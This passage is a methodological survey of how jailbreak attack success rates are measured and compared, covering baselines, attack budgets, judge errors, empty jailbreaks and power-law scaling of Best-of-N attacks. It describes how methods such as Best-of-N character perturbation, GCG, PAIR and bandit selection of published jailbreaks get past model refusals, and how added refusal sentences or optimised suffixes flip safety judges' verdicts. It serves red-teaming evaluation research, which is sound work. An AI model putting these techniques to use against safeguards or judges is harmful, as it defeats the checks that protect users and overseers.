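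Under the strictest of the three procedures, plain resampling reached 50%, higher than any of the eight jailbreak methods that Nguyen and colleagues ran on the same model and requests. The best of those, a science-fiction template called DeepInception, reached 30%, and GCG reached 18%. This comparison is as unfair as the one between 0.89 and 0.31, but in the other direction, because DeepInception and GCG each got one response per goal and no other jailbreak method got more than 25.

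The fair baseline for a best-of-N rate is N responses to the unchanged request, sampled from the same model with the same settings. The search method contributes only the success beyond that baseline. If the target model runs at temperature zero, resampling returns nearly the same response each time, so it isn't a useful baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a stronger baseline, Best-of-N jailbreaking, which randomly changes the prompt before each try and also works at temperature zero.

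Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping the outcome for every request as well as the total. On Vicuna-7B, the bare requests succeeded 24% of the time with one response each, and GCG succeeded 34% of the time. Records for each request would show whether GCG succeeded on the same requests plus a few more, or on a largely different set, which can't be determined from the totals.

### Whether the goals are harmful

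Chouldechova and colleagues describe Llama 2 7B Chat as one of the safest models in that study, so its baseline of 0.31 from one plain request is surprisingly high. Baselines in the study ranged from 0.8 to 0.94 for some categories of request. The researchers read the 160 requests to find out why.

Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories of use that major providers forbid. The adult content category includes questions about how to use adult dating apps successfully and how subscriptions to adult websites work. No reasonable reading of a provider's policy forbids answering those. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and clearly be allowed in two.

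Most of the borderline requests begin with "can you" or "could you", such as one asking whether the model can write campaign material for various demographic groups. A model can answer yes and ask for details without producing anything forbidden. Chu and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks succeed on over 80% of political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban, but a high rate on these ten requests is weak evidence of whether the ban holds.

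The 0.83 figure for plain resampling has the same problem, because Chouldechova and colleagues measured it on these 160 requests. Some of the successes must be ordinary answers to harmless questions. Nguyen and colleagues used more plainly harmful requests, so their lower figure of 50% is probably the better guide to what resampling can do, although the judge and the temperature also differed.

A list of clearly harmful requests can still misrepresent the goals that matter. Nguyen and colleagues used a subset that earlier researchers had selected to remove near-duplicates, yet three of its 50 requests ask how to hack a government database. That topic counts three times, and because the three requests will tend to succeed or fail together, the list provides less evidence than 50 unrelated requests would. Wording can also affect the success rate. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla,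 Ritik and colleagues, 2026) sorted harmful requests into simple ones and ones phrased in specialist jargon. Without a jailbreak, the jargon-heavy requests had an 11% higher success rate on average.

Comparisons between kinds of harm are especially unreliable. If a model complies with 60% of requests about fraud and 20% of requests about weapons, it may be more vulnerable to fraud requests, or the fraud requests may have been milder. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a novice exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. Comparing the two rates would make sense if both sets of requests came from real users, because the rates would then measure how often the model complies in practice.

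### A ranking that depends on the budget

Even with perfect judges and well-chosen goals, the ranking of two models can reverse when the number of attempts per request changes. Suppose a tester sends 100 requests to each model. For Model A, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 on 20 requests, 0.001 on 30 and zero on the other 50. For Model B, the probability is 0.2 on 25 requests and zero on the other 75. If attempts are independent, the expected success rates are as follows.

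| Attempts per goal | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 22.3% |
| 50 | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| 392 | 29.7% | 25.0% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 25.0% |

Model B looks two and a half times as vulnerable as Model A at one attempt, but half as vulnerable at 10,000. Their attack success rates are equal at about 180 attempts. Model B has fewer weak points, but an attacker finds them sooner. A single percentage for each model can't show this, so a reader who sees 2% for Model A in one paper and 25% for Model B in another learns almost nothing about which is safer.

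The ranking of two search methods can also reverse in real experiments. Nguyen and colleagues tested DeepInception and a rewriting method on Vicuna. DeepInception's attack success rate was 32% with one response, and the rewriting method's was 64% with up to 25. When they allowed each method five responses, DeepInception's rate rose to 66% and the rewriting method's fell to 16%. They also cut the rewriting method from five parallel searches to one in the second test, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

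Both sides of a comparison should have the same budget, but the unit for measuring that budget is hard to choose because an attack uses several kinds of resource, and methods use them in different proportions.

### Counting calls to the target model

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, gave eleven black-box methods the same number of calls to the target model. They counted every response as one call, including refusals and warm-up responses, and plotted the success rate at each budget from 1 to 100 calls. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP had a higher success rate than Best-of-N jailbreaking after five calls (60.5% against 43.5%) but a lower one after 100 (91.5% against 96.0%).

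With access equalised in this way, simple methods did well. Averaged over five models, Best-of-N reached 81.3% after 100 calls, beating six of the seven methods that use a language model to write prompts. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, reached 90.7% with eight fixed templates. The advantage did not extend to newer commercial models, which He and colleagues tested with 20 calls, a different set of goals and a different judge. Best-of-N succeeded on 7% of goals for GPT-5 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under the same conditions it reached 33% and 36% on OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models, so the drop reflects the models as well as the smaller budget.

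Calls to the target can be counted exactly, but that count can miss work a method does elsewhere. ReNeLLM had the highest average success rate of the eleven methods, 98.7%, and needed only 3.9 calls to the target per goal. Before each of those calls, an attacker model rewrites the request and a filter checks that the result still reads as harmful. If it doesn't, the attacker model tries again, up to ten times. In the 20-call tests, ReNeLLM made about 19 attacker calls per goal, and TAP about 50. He and colleagues therefore report attacker calls separately, and found that no method needed the fewest calls of both kinds.

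Both counts leave out other resources that an attack uses. He and colleagues list the length of prompts and responses, the price of the service and the labour of writing templates. CodeAttack, for example, has eight templates and so uses at most eight calls, however long the templates took to write. The scheme also does not cover multi-turn attacks.

Most methods stop working on a goal once a judge reports a success, which saves calls but makes averages hard to interpret. In the invented example, suppose a tester allows 392 attempts on each of Model A's goals and stops at the first success. About 30 goals succeed, after an average of 67 attempts each, and the other 70 use all 392. Dividing the total attempts across all goals by the number of successes gives about 990. A paper could report either 67 or 990 as the average number of attempts per success. He and colleagues count the full limit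 for each failed goal when they average. This avoids the flatteringly low figure that comes from averaging only the successes, but their average then depends on where they set the limit.

Early stopping also makes the saved responses depend on the judge used during the search. If that judge wrongly counts a harmless response as a success, the search ends, even if it would have found a genuine success two attempts later. A stricter judge that rescores the saved responses will then count that goal as a failure.

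### Counting arithmetic

Attacks can also be compared by the number of arithmetic operations they require. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) estimate this number from the size of each model. Running a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about 2NL operations, and computing a gradient takes about twice that. The researchers add up the operations for the target model, the attacker model and the judge, then plot the success rate against the average total.

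On the base version of Tulu 3 8B, GCG, PAIR and a set of fixed templates all succeeded on 100% of goals within ten steps, so a table of success rates would show them as equal. However, to reach 50%, the templates needed 9.2 trillion operations, PAIR 11.2 trillion and GCG 59.3 trillion. This version has had no safety training, so the gap mainly reflects how much compute one step of each method takes.

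Counting arithmetic operations puts GCG and PAIR on one axis, but comparisons between models need care. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG needed 20 times as many operations to reach 50% success on Qwen2.5-7B as on the 0.5B version, while fixed templates needed only 2.8 times as many. They conclude that size protects against GCG far more than against templates. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so by their formula each pass through it takes about 15 times as many operations. Most of the 20-fold increase would therefore appear even if GCG needed hardly any more steps. The success rate after ten steps, which fell from 99% on the smaller model to 73% on the larger, is better evidence that the larger model resists GCG more. GCG normally runs for 500 steps, though, so these results cover only the start of an attack.

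Whether Generation Exploitation or GCG had the larger budget also depends on the unit. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, calculate that the single response at the end of a standard GCG run accounts for less than 0.01% of the run's arithmetic. If that holds roughly for Llama 2 13B Chat, 392 responses would take less than 4% of the arithmetic of one GCG run. GCG would then have had at least 25 times Generation Exploitation's budget in arithmetic, even though Generation Exploitation had 392 times GCG's budget in responses. Huang and colleagues' comparison is unfair by either measure, and which method it favoured depends on whether a real attacker would run out of responses or arithmetic first.

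Attacks use compute inefficiently when they devote almost all of it to optimisation and almost none to sampling. Beyer and colleagues saved the prompts from every step of five existing attacks, including GCG and PAIR, and sampled many responses to them. Adding samples raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same compute, or reached the same success rate with up to 100 times less compute. It also changed how some models ranked on safety. An attack that samples only one response therefore understates the success rate it could reach with the same compute.

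Attack effort can't be measured in arithmetic operations for many of the most important models, because they are closed commercial models and nobody outside the company can count the operations. He and colleagues add that two attacks using the same number of operations can differ greatly in how much they expose the attacker to detection. A search on the attacker's own copy of a model alerts no one, while a thousand queries to a monitored service may get the account closed.

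### Discounting slow successes

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, try to fold cost into the success rate itself. Each goal receives the score

max(0, S − c(K/M)²),

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the number of steps after the first, M is the most steps allowed, and c sets the size of the penalty. They use c = 0.2, so an immediate success scores 1 and a success at the very end scores 0.8. Averaging over goals gives the discounted rate. They justify the penalty by the risk of detection, since each call to a protected system is another chance for its operator to notice the attack.

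Menon and Cheng applied the new score to GCG with 250 steps, PAIR with 20 steps and PAP, which uses a single persuasive rewording. Across three models, the score lowered GCG's success rate by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points and PAIR's by 3.4 to 12, and left PAP's unchanged. PAIR's discounted rates are exactly 0.8 times its plain ones on every model, because Menon and Cheng counted every success as taking the full 20 steps. The score therefore doesn't measure how quickly PAIR succeeds.

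Menon and Cheng penalise GCG too little for its steps, because they count only those up to the suffix with the lowest loss. GCG runs all 250 steps, and nobody knows which suffix will be the best until the run ends. The penalty is also hard to justify, because the steps run on the attacker's own copy of the model, where there is no operator to notice them. And because each method's step count is divided by its own limit, a PAIR success at step 20 is penalised as much as a GCG success at step 250.

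The value of c can change which attack ranks higher. On Mistral-7B, PAIR succeeded on 31% of goals and PAP on 25%. With c = 0.2, PAIR drops to 24.8% and falls just behind PAP, but with c = 0.1 it stays ahead at 27.9%. Menon and Cheng recommend publishing the plain rate alongside the discounted one, which lets readers see the size of the penalty but not replace it with one that fits their own situation.

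### Curves of attempts to success

A curve avoids that choice by showing the success rate at every budget. Talokar and colleagues borrow the method from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Let T be the number of the attempt on which a goal first succeeds, or infinity if it never does. The discovery curve is

D(n) = P(T ≤ n),

the share of goals achieved within n attempts. In their experiments an attempt is a complete strategy of up to ten conversational turns, and each goal gets at most ten strategies.

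If all ten strategies fail on a goal, that goal is *censored*, meaning the tester knows that T is greater than 10 but not whether it is 11 or infinity. Talokar and colleagues use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for such data. When every unsuccessful goal gets the same number of attempts, the estimator just gives the running share of successes. It becomes useful when some searches end early, for instance because a service fails after four attempts, since it counts those goals as untested from then on rather than as failures. This is valid only if the interruption is unrelated to the goal's chance of success, and a ban triggered by the most dangerous requests would break that assumption.

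The sum of D(1) to D(10) gives one number for comparing curves, where D(k) is the share of goals that succeed within the first k strategies. If half the goals succeed on the first strategy and the rest never succeed, the sum is 5. If the same half succeed only on the tenth, the sum is 0.5, although the final success rate is 50% in both cases. The sum depends on the limit of ten strategies, and two curves that cross can have equal sums, so it works best as a supplement to the plot.

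Two models' success curves sometimes cross as the attack budget grows. Ehghaghi and colleagues used PAIR to attack Qwen3-4B and a version of it with extra safety training. The original model resisted better at small budgets, but the safety-trained version resisted better at larger ones. Curves also show how early the successes come. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), 247 of TAP's 477 successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, as did 364 of its 670 against Fable 5.1. The study interprets this as a sign of diminishing returns from deeper search. Some flattening would occur with any search, because the easiest goals succeed first.

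### Work done before the first attempt

Every unit so far counts the resources an attacker uses on a goal after the search for that goal begins, but some methods do most of their work before then. Shukla and colleagues study an attacker with no expertise who has a collection of 70 published jailbreaks and doesn't know which works best on a given model. Testing 100 jailbreaks on 1,000 requests each would take 100,000 calls.

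They treat the choice of jailbreak as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler who must learn which slot machine pays best while playing. The attacker starts with equal weights on all 70 jailbreaks. For each practice request, an algorithm such as EXP3 picks a jailbreak at random according to the weights, then adjusts them based on whether it succeeds, so that successful jailbreaks are picked more often. With enough practice requests, the average success rate provably approaches that of the best single jailbreak in the collection. This takes roughly one call per practice request.

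After practising on 9,036 requests, the attacker gets one attempt at each of 1,239 new ones. Its success rate, averaged over 15 open models, was as high as 97%. A count of attempts per request leaves out the practice, so a table of one-shot rates would list this result beside those of methods that had none. Such a count also leaves out the training of investigator models and the optimisation of GCG suffixes on many requests at once.

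The 9,036 practice calls add about seven calls per request when spread over the 1,239 test requests. An attacker with a single goal would have to make all of them, or none if someone else had already published which jailbreak works best on that model.

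## How much of the result depends on who judges success?

Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into Zulu, Hmong, Guarani and Scots Gaelic, sent them to three models and translated the responses back into English. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 144 of the 150 request-model pairs as successes (96.0%), while another judge counted 4 (2.7%). On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final responses contained no refusal because the model had translated the request back into English instead of answering it.

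### What each kind of judge counts

Refusal-phrase matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of refusals, such as apologies. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it also counts jokes, gibberish and answers to a different question as successes.

Trained classifiers, which learn from labelled examples, differ in what they check. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, checks whether the response is a clear instance of the requested behaviour. Meta's Llama Guard checks whether the text itself is unsafe. OpenAI's moderation service evaluates the response without the request and has no category for misinformation.

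A prompted language model is a general-purpose model given grading instructions, which range from one line asking for a score out of five to a long list of rules.

Human experts can check whether the content is correct, but only in fields they know. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) note that an annotator who can tell whether code would work may still accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Annotators also need a definition of success. Wan and colleagues counted instructions for weapons or hacking as successful attacks even if the steps would fail, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm.

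Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. To judge success, 39 of them used classifiers, 35 used prompted models, 14 used phrase matching and 13 used human judges, often in combination. Only five papers wrote their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition.

In one comparison, eight judges scored the same 1,040 responses to GCG attacks, half from Llama-2-7B and half from Llama-3-8B. One annotator found success rates of 4.2% and 5.0%, which is no real difference. The HarmBench classifier reported 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's service reported 3.5% and 7.7%. The classifier had missed many of Llama 3's answers to misinformation requests, and the service had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Only the gap reported by OpenAI's service remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but two papers that each used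 one of these judges could have disagreed about which model was safer.

When a judge gives scores, the success rate also depends on the pass mark. Wan and colleagues got a success rate of 4.6% with a pass mark of three out of five, and 1.3% with a pass mark of five, from the same set of scores.

### What judging errors do to a rate

Let α be the true success rate. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

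measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true success rate of 0.5, and a judge that classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly. For the first system, the judge's true positive rate is 0.90 and its false positive rate is 0.30, so the measured success rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. For the second, those rates are 0.76 and 0.16, which gives 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. The first system looks clearly less safe, although the systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both.

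Judges' error rates vary with the model being judged. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often mistook safe responses from Claude 2.1 for harmful ones, but rarely did so with other models. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, a GPT-4.1-mini judge had especially low agreement with people on responses from DeepSeek and Qwen3.

If a tester knows both error rates, the formula can be turned round:

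α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This works only if the error rates were measured on responses like those in the experiment. It also becomes very noisy when TPR and FPR are close, because the judge can barely distinguish successes from failures.

### Four judges against human votes

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared a trained classifier and three prompted models as judges of 596 responses that people had labelled for HarmBench. The majority vote of three annotators was "harmful" for 45% of the responses. Precision in the table below is the share of a judge's "harmful" verdicts that agreed with that vote. The last column is calculated from the first two and the number of harmful responses.

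| Judge | TPR | Precision | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 64.8% | 81.0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 17.4% | 94.0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 5.9% | 88.9% | 3% |

The classifier flagged too much, and the prompted models missed much of the harm. Gao used small open models and did not tune their instructions, so the low figures are weak evidence about how well larger models with better instructions would judge.

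Gao then tried to change the judges' correct "harmful" verdicts by adding harmless text around the harmful content without changing its wording. Depending on the model, at least one of four such additions changed 57% to 100% of the prompted models' verdicts, though two of these models had only 16 and 47 verdicts to test. A single refusal sentence at the start was enough in 39% to 88% of cases. The classifier changed only 3.4% of its verdicts, but with access to its weights, Gao used GCG to find suffixes that changed 21 of 30 verdicts in only 50 steps of search. Two annotators read 80 of the changed responses and, after settling five disagreements, judged all 80 to be still harmful. In two of those five, the refusal sentence had misled an annotator too.

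These errors lower the success rate, so a target model that apologises and then answers anyway could look safer than one that answers directly.

Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. For the classifier, this turns 53% into 44%, close to the human figure. For Phi-3.5-mini, it turns 36% into 29%, which is further from the truth. Gao acknowledges the reason, which is that the correction ignores harmful responses the judge missed. Precision also depends on how common real successes are. The classifier's FPR in this test was about 16%. If its error rates were the same on a model with a true success rate of 5%, it would report 20%, and multiplying by 0.835 would only lower that to 17%. The formula with TPR and FPR would recover the 5%.

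### Search multiplies the errors

False successes accumulate over attempts just as real ones do. If a model never gives a harmful response but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, and the errors are independent, about 39.5% of goals will appear to succeed after 50 attempts and 98% after 392. A perfect judge would report the same 98% for a model that really gives a harmful response 1% of the time, so readers can't distinguish the two models by their best-of-392 rates.

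A judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. It may keep flagging refusals of one request as harmful because they repeat the request's dangerous vocabulary, but never flag refusals of another. The overall success rate is then inflated less than if the errors were independent, but the inflation is concentrated on certain goals.

To keep false successes below 5% of goals after 392 independent attempts, a judge could wrongly flag at most one in about 7,600 harmless responses. Demonstrating this error rate with 95% confidence would take about 23,000 labelled harmless responses without a single mistake. Reading the responses that the judge flags takes much less work.

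The judge also affects how many requests seem unable to elicit a harmful response. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) used two judges to score the same 12 million responses from Qwen2.5-3B, 30,000 for each of 400 requests. According to the HarmBench classifier, two requests never produced a harmful response. When both judges had to agree that a response was harmful, 23 requests never produced one.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) checked whether the apparent successes found by heavy sampling were actually harmful. They ran five attacks on four open models, used one judge to select apparent successes, and had people label 6,642 of them. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unmodified requests, although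 it had agreed with people on 90% of Gao's responses.

The two results are compatible, because Schwinn and colleagues tested judges only on responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, rightly or wrongly. Most responses in a red-teaming experiment are plain refusals, which are easier to classify. But a best-of-N rate depends on the flagged responses. On Gemma-3-1B, Best-of-N jailbreaking had the highest reported success rate of the attacks shown, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the judge's precision for that attack. This correction probably lowers the rate too much for goals with several flagged responses, since the attack succeeds if even one of them is harmful.

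### When the judge steers the search

An optimiser that uses a judge as its score can exploit the judge's mistakes, because the false positive rate is an average and can be much higher for some inputs than for others. Suppose one input produces harmful responses 60% of the time, and the judge flags 95% of them and almost nothing else. Its average score is about 0.57. Another input produces only harmless responses, but in a style that the judge flags 70% of the time, so its average score is 0.70. The search will select the second input and keep refining whatever feature causes the false positives.

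Schwinn and colleagues tested Geisler and colleagues' version of GCG, which optimises a judge's score. On the responses this attack elicited from Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge had an AUROC of 0.48, compared with 0.64 for ordinary GCG. AUROC is the probability that the judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. They also found that people's ratings of how harmful the flagged responses were stayed roughly flat during optimisation. Optimisation may still have produced more real successes, if the number of flagged responses grew while the share of real successes among them stayed the same.

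### Successes that contain nothing useful

Even a response that really attempts the request may be worthless to an attacker. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% for sending GPT-4 requests in Scots Gaelic. The full responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They therefore built a judge, StrongREJECT, that scores usefulness:

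score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two are marks out of five rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing response that is neither specific nor convincing.

Souly and colleagues compared nine automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overestimated harmfulness by 0.484 on average, while StrongREJECT overestimated it by 0.012. Phrase matching also tended to rank jailbreaks in the wrong order. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

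To find out why so many successes were empty, Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to prompts where refusal wasn't an issue. These were harmful requests for Dolphin, a model without safety training, and ordinary exam questions for GPT-4o. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to lower answer quality the most.

StrongREJECT can't establish whether an answer is true, because a specific and convincing set of instructions may still be wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, solved this by using questions with known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse harmless mathematics or multiple-choice biology questions, applied jailbreaks, and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is

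(original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy,

where the original accuracy is the model's accuracy before it learned or was told to refuse, and the jailbroken accuracy leaves out refusals.

PAIR reduced accuracy on school mathematics by up to 92%, while putting many examples of compliance in the prompt barely reduced it. An attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy fell. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused mathematics problems reworded to involve crimes and weapons. PAIR and TAP got it to answer over 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%. Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that larger Llama models lost less accuracy.

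Later measurements, however, suggest that stronger models keep most of their capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five biology and science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. The gap is partly because most of the jailbreaks were ciphers, and stronger models could decode messages that Haiku could not. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for prefixes that evade a safety classifier.

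The two studies used different attacks. PAIR rewrites the question and can damage it, whereas Zhu, Wang and colleagues used fixed templates and reported the best result from ten ways of asking for the answer. Their finding shows that a developer can't count on jailbreaks making a strong model much less useful, but it doesn't show that PAIR no longer reduces accuracy. The loss was larger on questions that need reasoning. In a preliminary test on a task with several steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average.

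### Checks that testers can afford

A person should read the responses judged successful before publishing the success rate. If a search on 100 goals stops at the first success for each goal, there are at most 100 responses to read. Schwinn and colleagues recommend saving several flagged responses per goal, so that one false positive doesn't decide the result. The judge's errors are easier to diagnose when there are more than two labels. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) used four labels (refusal, harmful compliance, harmless compliance and incoherent) and found that its judge labelled many refusals as compliance but rarely made the opposite error.

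Reading only the responses judged successful doesn't reveal the harmful ones that the judge missed. Reading every rejected response takes a long time, but an annotator can start with those on which faster judges disagree. Wan and colleagues' eight judges disagreed on 112 of the 1,040 responses, and those 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes that the annotator found.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target model and each search method, which takes many labels. If a judge wrongly flags 5 of 100 harmless responses, its true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Labelling even 100 harmless responses for every combination of five models and ten methods would take 5,000 labels, so a tester with less money should start with the combinations that the main claim compares.

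The judge that guides the search should not produce the final count. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* used a fast scorer during the attacks and a five-model panel like Franco's afterwards. The panel members disagreed widely. GPT-6 Astra Pro labelled 66.5% of the 6,840 attempts harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 20.0% harmful. We can't tell from those percentages alone whether Gemini missed harmful attempts or the others labelled harmless ones as harmful.

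Using a separate judge removes errors that only the first one makes, but not errors that both share. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. When three of the four judges misjudged a response, the fourth usually did too, so a panel needs the same human audit as a single judge.

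## How does success grow with the number of attempts?

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tried each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times and read every response that their judge flagged. Their method needs no gradients and no attacker model. Before each attempt, a program randomly shuffles letters within words, switches some letters between upper and lower case, and alters a few characters, while keeping the request legible. The program sends each changed version once, at a temperature of 1, and stops when a response succeeds or the attempts run out.

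The search succeeded on 89% of the requests for GPT-4o, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When Hughes and colleagues sent each request once, unchanged, the rates were 0.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. After 100 attempts of the search, the rate was already 50% for GPT-4o and 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hughes and colleagues counted a response as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete, so a stricter definition would lower these figures.

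With 500 attempts per request, randomly changing the request produced success rates 3.5 to 22 times as high as resampling with the request unchanged, depending on the model. The models date from 2024, so these figures are out of date. Later researchers have been more interested in how the success rate grows with the number of attempts, because if that growth is predictable, a tester could measure the rate at 100 attempts and work out what it would be at 10,000.

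### The reported power law

Let S(N) be the best-of-N rate. Hughes and colleagues plotted −log S(N), which is 0 when every goal succeeds and grows as the success rate falls. On logarithmic axes the points lay close to a straight line for most models, which means that

−log S(N) ≈ cN^(−a),

where c and a are constants for each model. This is a power law: multiplying N by ten always multiplies −log S(N) by the same factor, 10^(−a).

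In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), the fitted values for GPT-4o are c = 3.64 and a = 0.395. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore multiplies −log S(N) by about 0.40. The fitted success rate is 55% at 100 attempts, 79% at 1,000 and 91% at 10,000. Among the other models that followed the law, a ranged from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini.

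Hughes and colleagues also fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate at 10,000. For text, the average error was 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that ended with high success rates.

### Why the average falls so slowly

A power law is surprising because the probability of failing every attempt on a single goal falls exponentially, which is much faster. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Schaeffer and colleagues found this exponential fall on each goal in their data, and a power law only in the average over goals.

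This happens because goals differ in difficulty. The easy ones succeed early, so after N attempts the remaining failures are mostly goals whose per-attempt success probability p is below about 1/N. The average failure rate can then fall only as fast as the share of such goals shrinks as N grows.

The Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, makes this exact. Suppose p varies between goals with density p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1)/B(a, b), where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The smaller a is, the more goals have a p close to zero. The average failure rate after N attempts is

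F(N) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N · p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1)/B(a, b) dp = B(a, b + N)/B(a, b).

The second step works because (1 − p)^N combines with (1 − p)^(b−1), which leaves the same integral with b + N in place of b. For large N,

F(N) ≈ [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] · N^(−a),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. Every goal's failure probability falls exponentially, but the average falls as a power of N, and the exponent is the a of the Beta distribution.

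With a = 0.5 and b = 5, the average p is about 9%. The table compares the failure rate for these goals with the rate for goals that all have p equal to this average.

| Attempts per goal | Failure rate, unequal goals | Failure rate, equal goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 56.8% | 38.6% |
| 100 | 21.3% | 0.007% |
| 1,000 | 6.9% | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 2.2% | practically 0 |

A one-shot test can't distinguish the two sets. After 100 attempts per goal, the first set still has a failure rate of 21%, because about 24% of its goals have a success probability below 1% per attempt. Increasing the attempts from 100 to 10,000 only reduces the failure rate to about a tenth of its previous value, since making 100 times as many attempts multiplies it by about 100^(−0.5) = 0.1.

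The derivation gives a power law for the failure rate, 1 − S(N), while Hughes and colleagues fitted one to −log S(N). The two quantities are nearly equal when success is close to 100%, but at a success rate of 50% they are 0.50 and 0.69. Variation between goals therefore explains the straight line at large N better than it explains the close fit at small N.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent a whenever the density of p near zero behaves like p^(a−1), even if the distribution isn't a Beta. They also prove the converse under mild conditions. At large N, the curve therefore depends only on the hardest goals. If every goal had a p above some positive minimum, the average would eventually fall exponentially. They use this to explain an exception, Llama 3 8B, for which success rose faster than any power law. The search had succeeded on every goal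 within its budget, so there were no nearly impossible goals to slow the average's fall.

To explain why goals are spread out in this way, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately choose tasks of varied difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to notice and publish a tidy power law than an untidy curve. If they are right, the exponent depends as much on the list of goals as on the model.

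### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Putting small-sample estimates of each goal's p into 1 − (1 − p)^N fails to predict large-N success rates for hard goals. A goal with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimate of zero, so its predicted success rate stays at zero however large N becomes. In the example with a = 0.5 and b = 5, this method would predict a failure rate of at least 21% at 10,000 attempts, when the true figure is 2.2%.

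It works better to estimate the distribution of p than each p separately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on synthetic data with a known exponent, and the relative error was about a tenth of what they got by fitting a straight line to the curve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the idea into a forecasting method called SABER. They make n attempts on each goal, count the successes, and find the a and b that make those counts most probable. A goal with no successes then counts as evidence that p is small, not that it is zero. The forecast uses only a and the failure rate already measured at n:

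F(N) ≈ F(n) · (n/N)^a.

In the invented example, F(100) = 21.3% and a = 0.5, so the forecast for 10,000 attempts is 2.1%, close to the true 2.2%.

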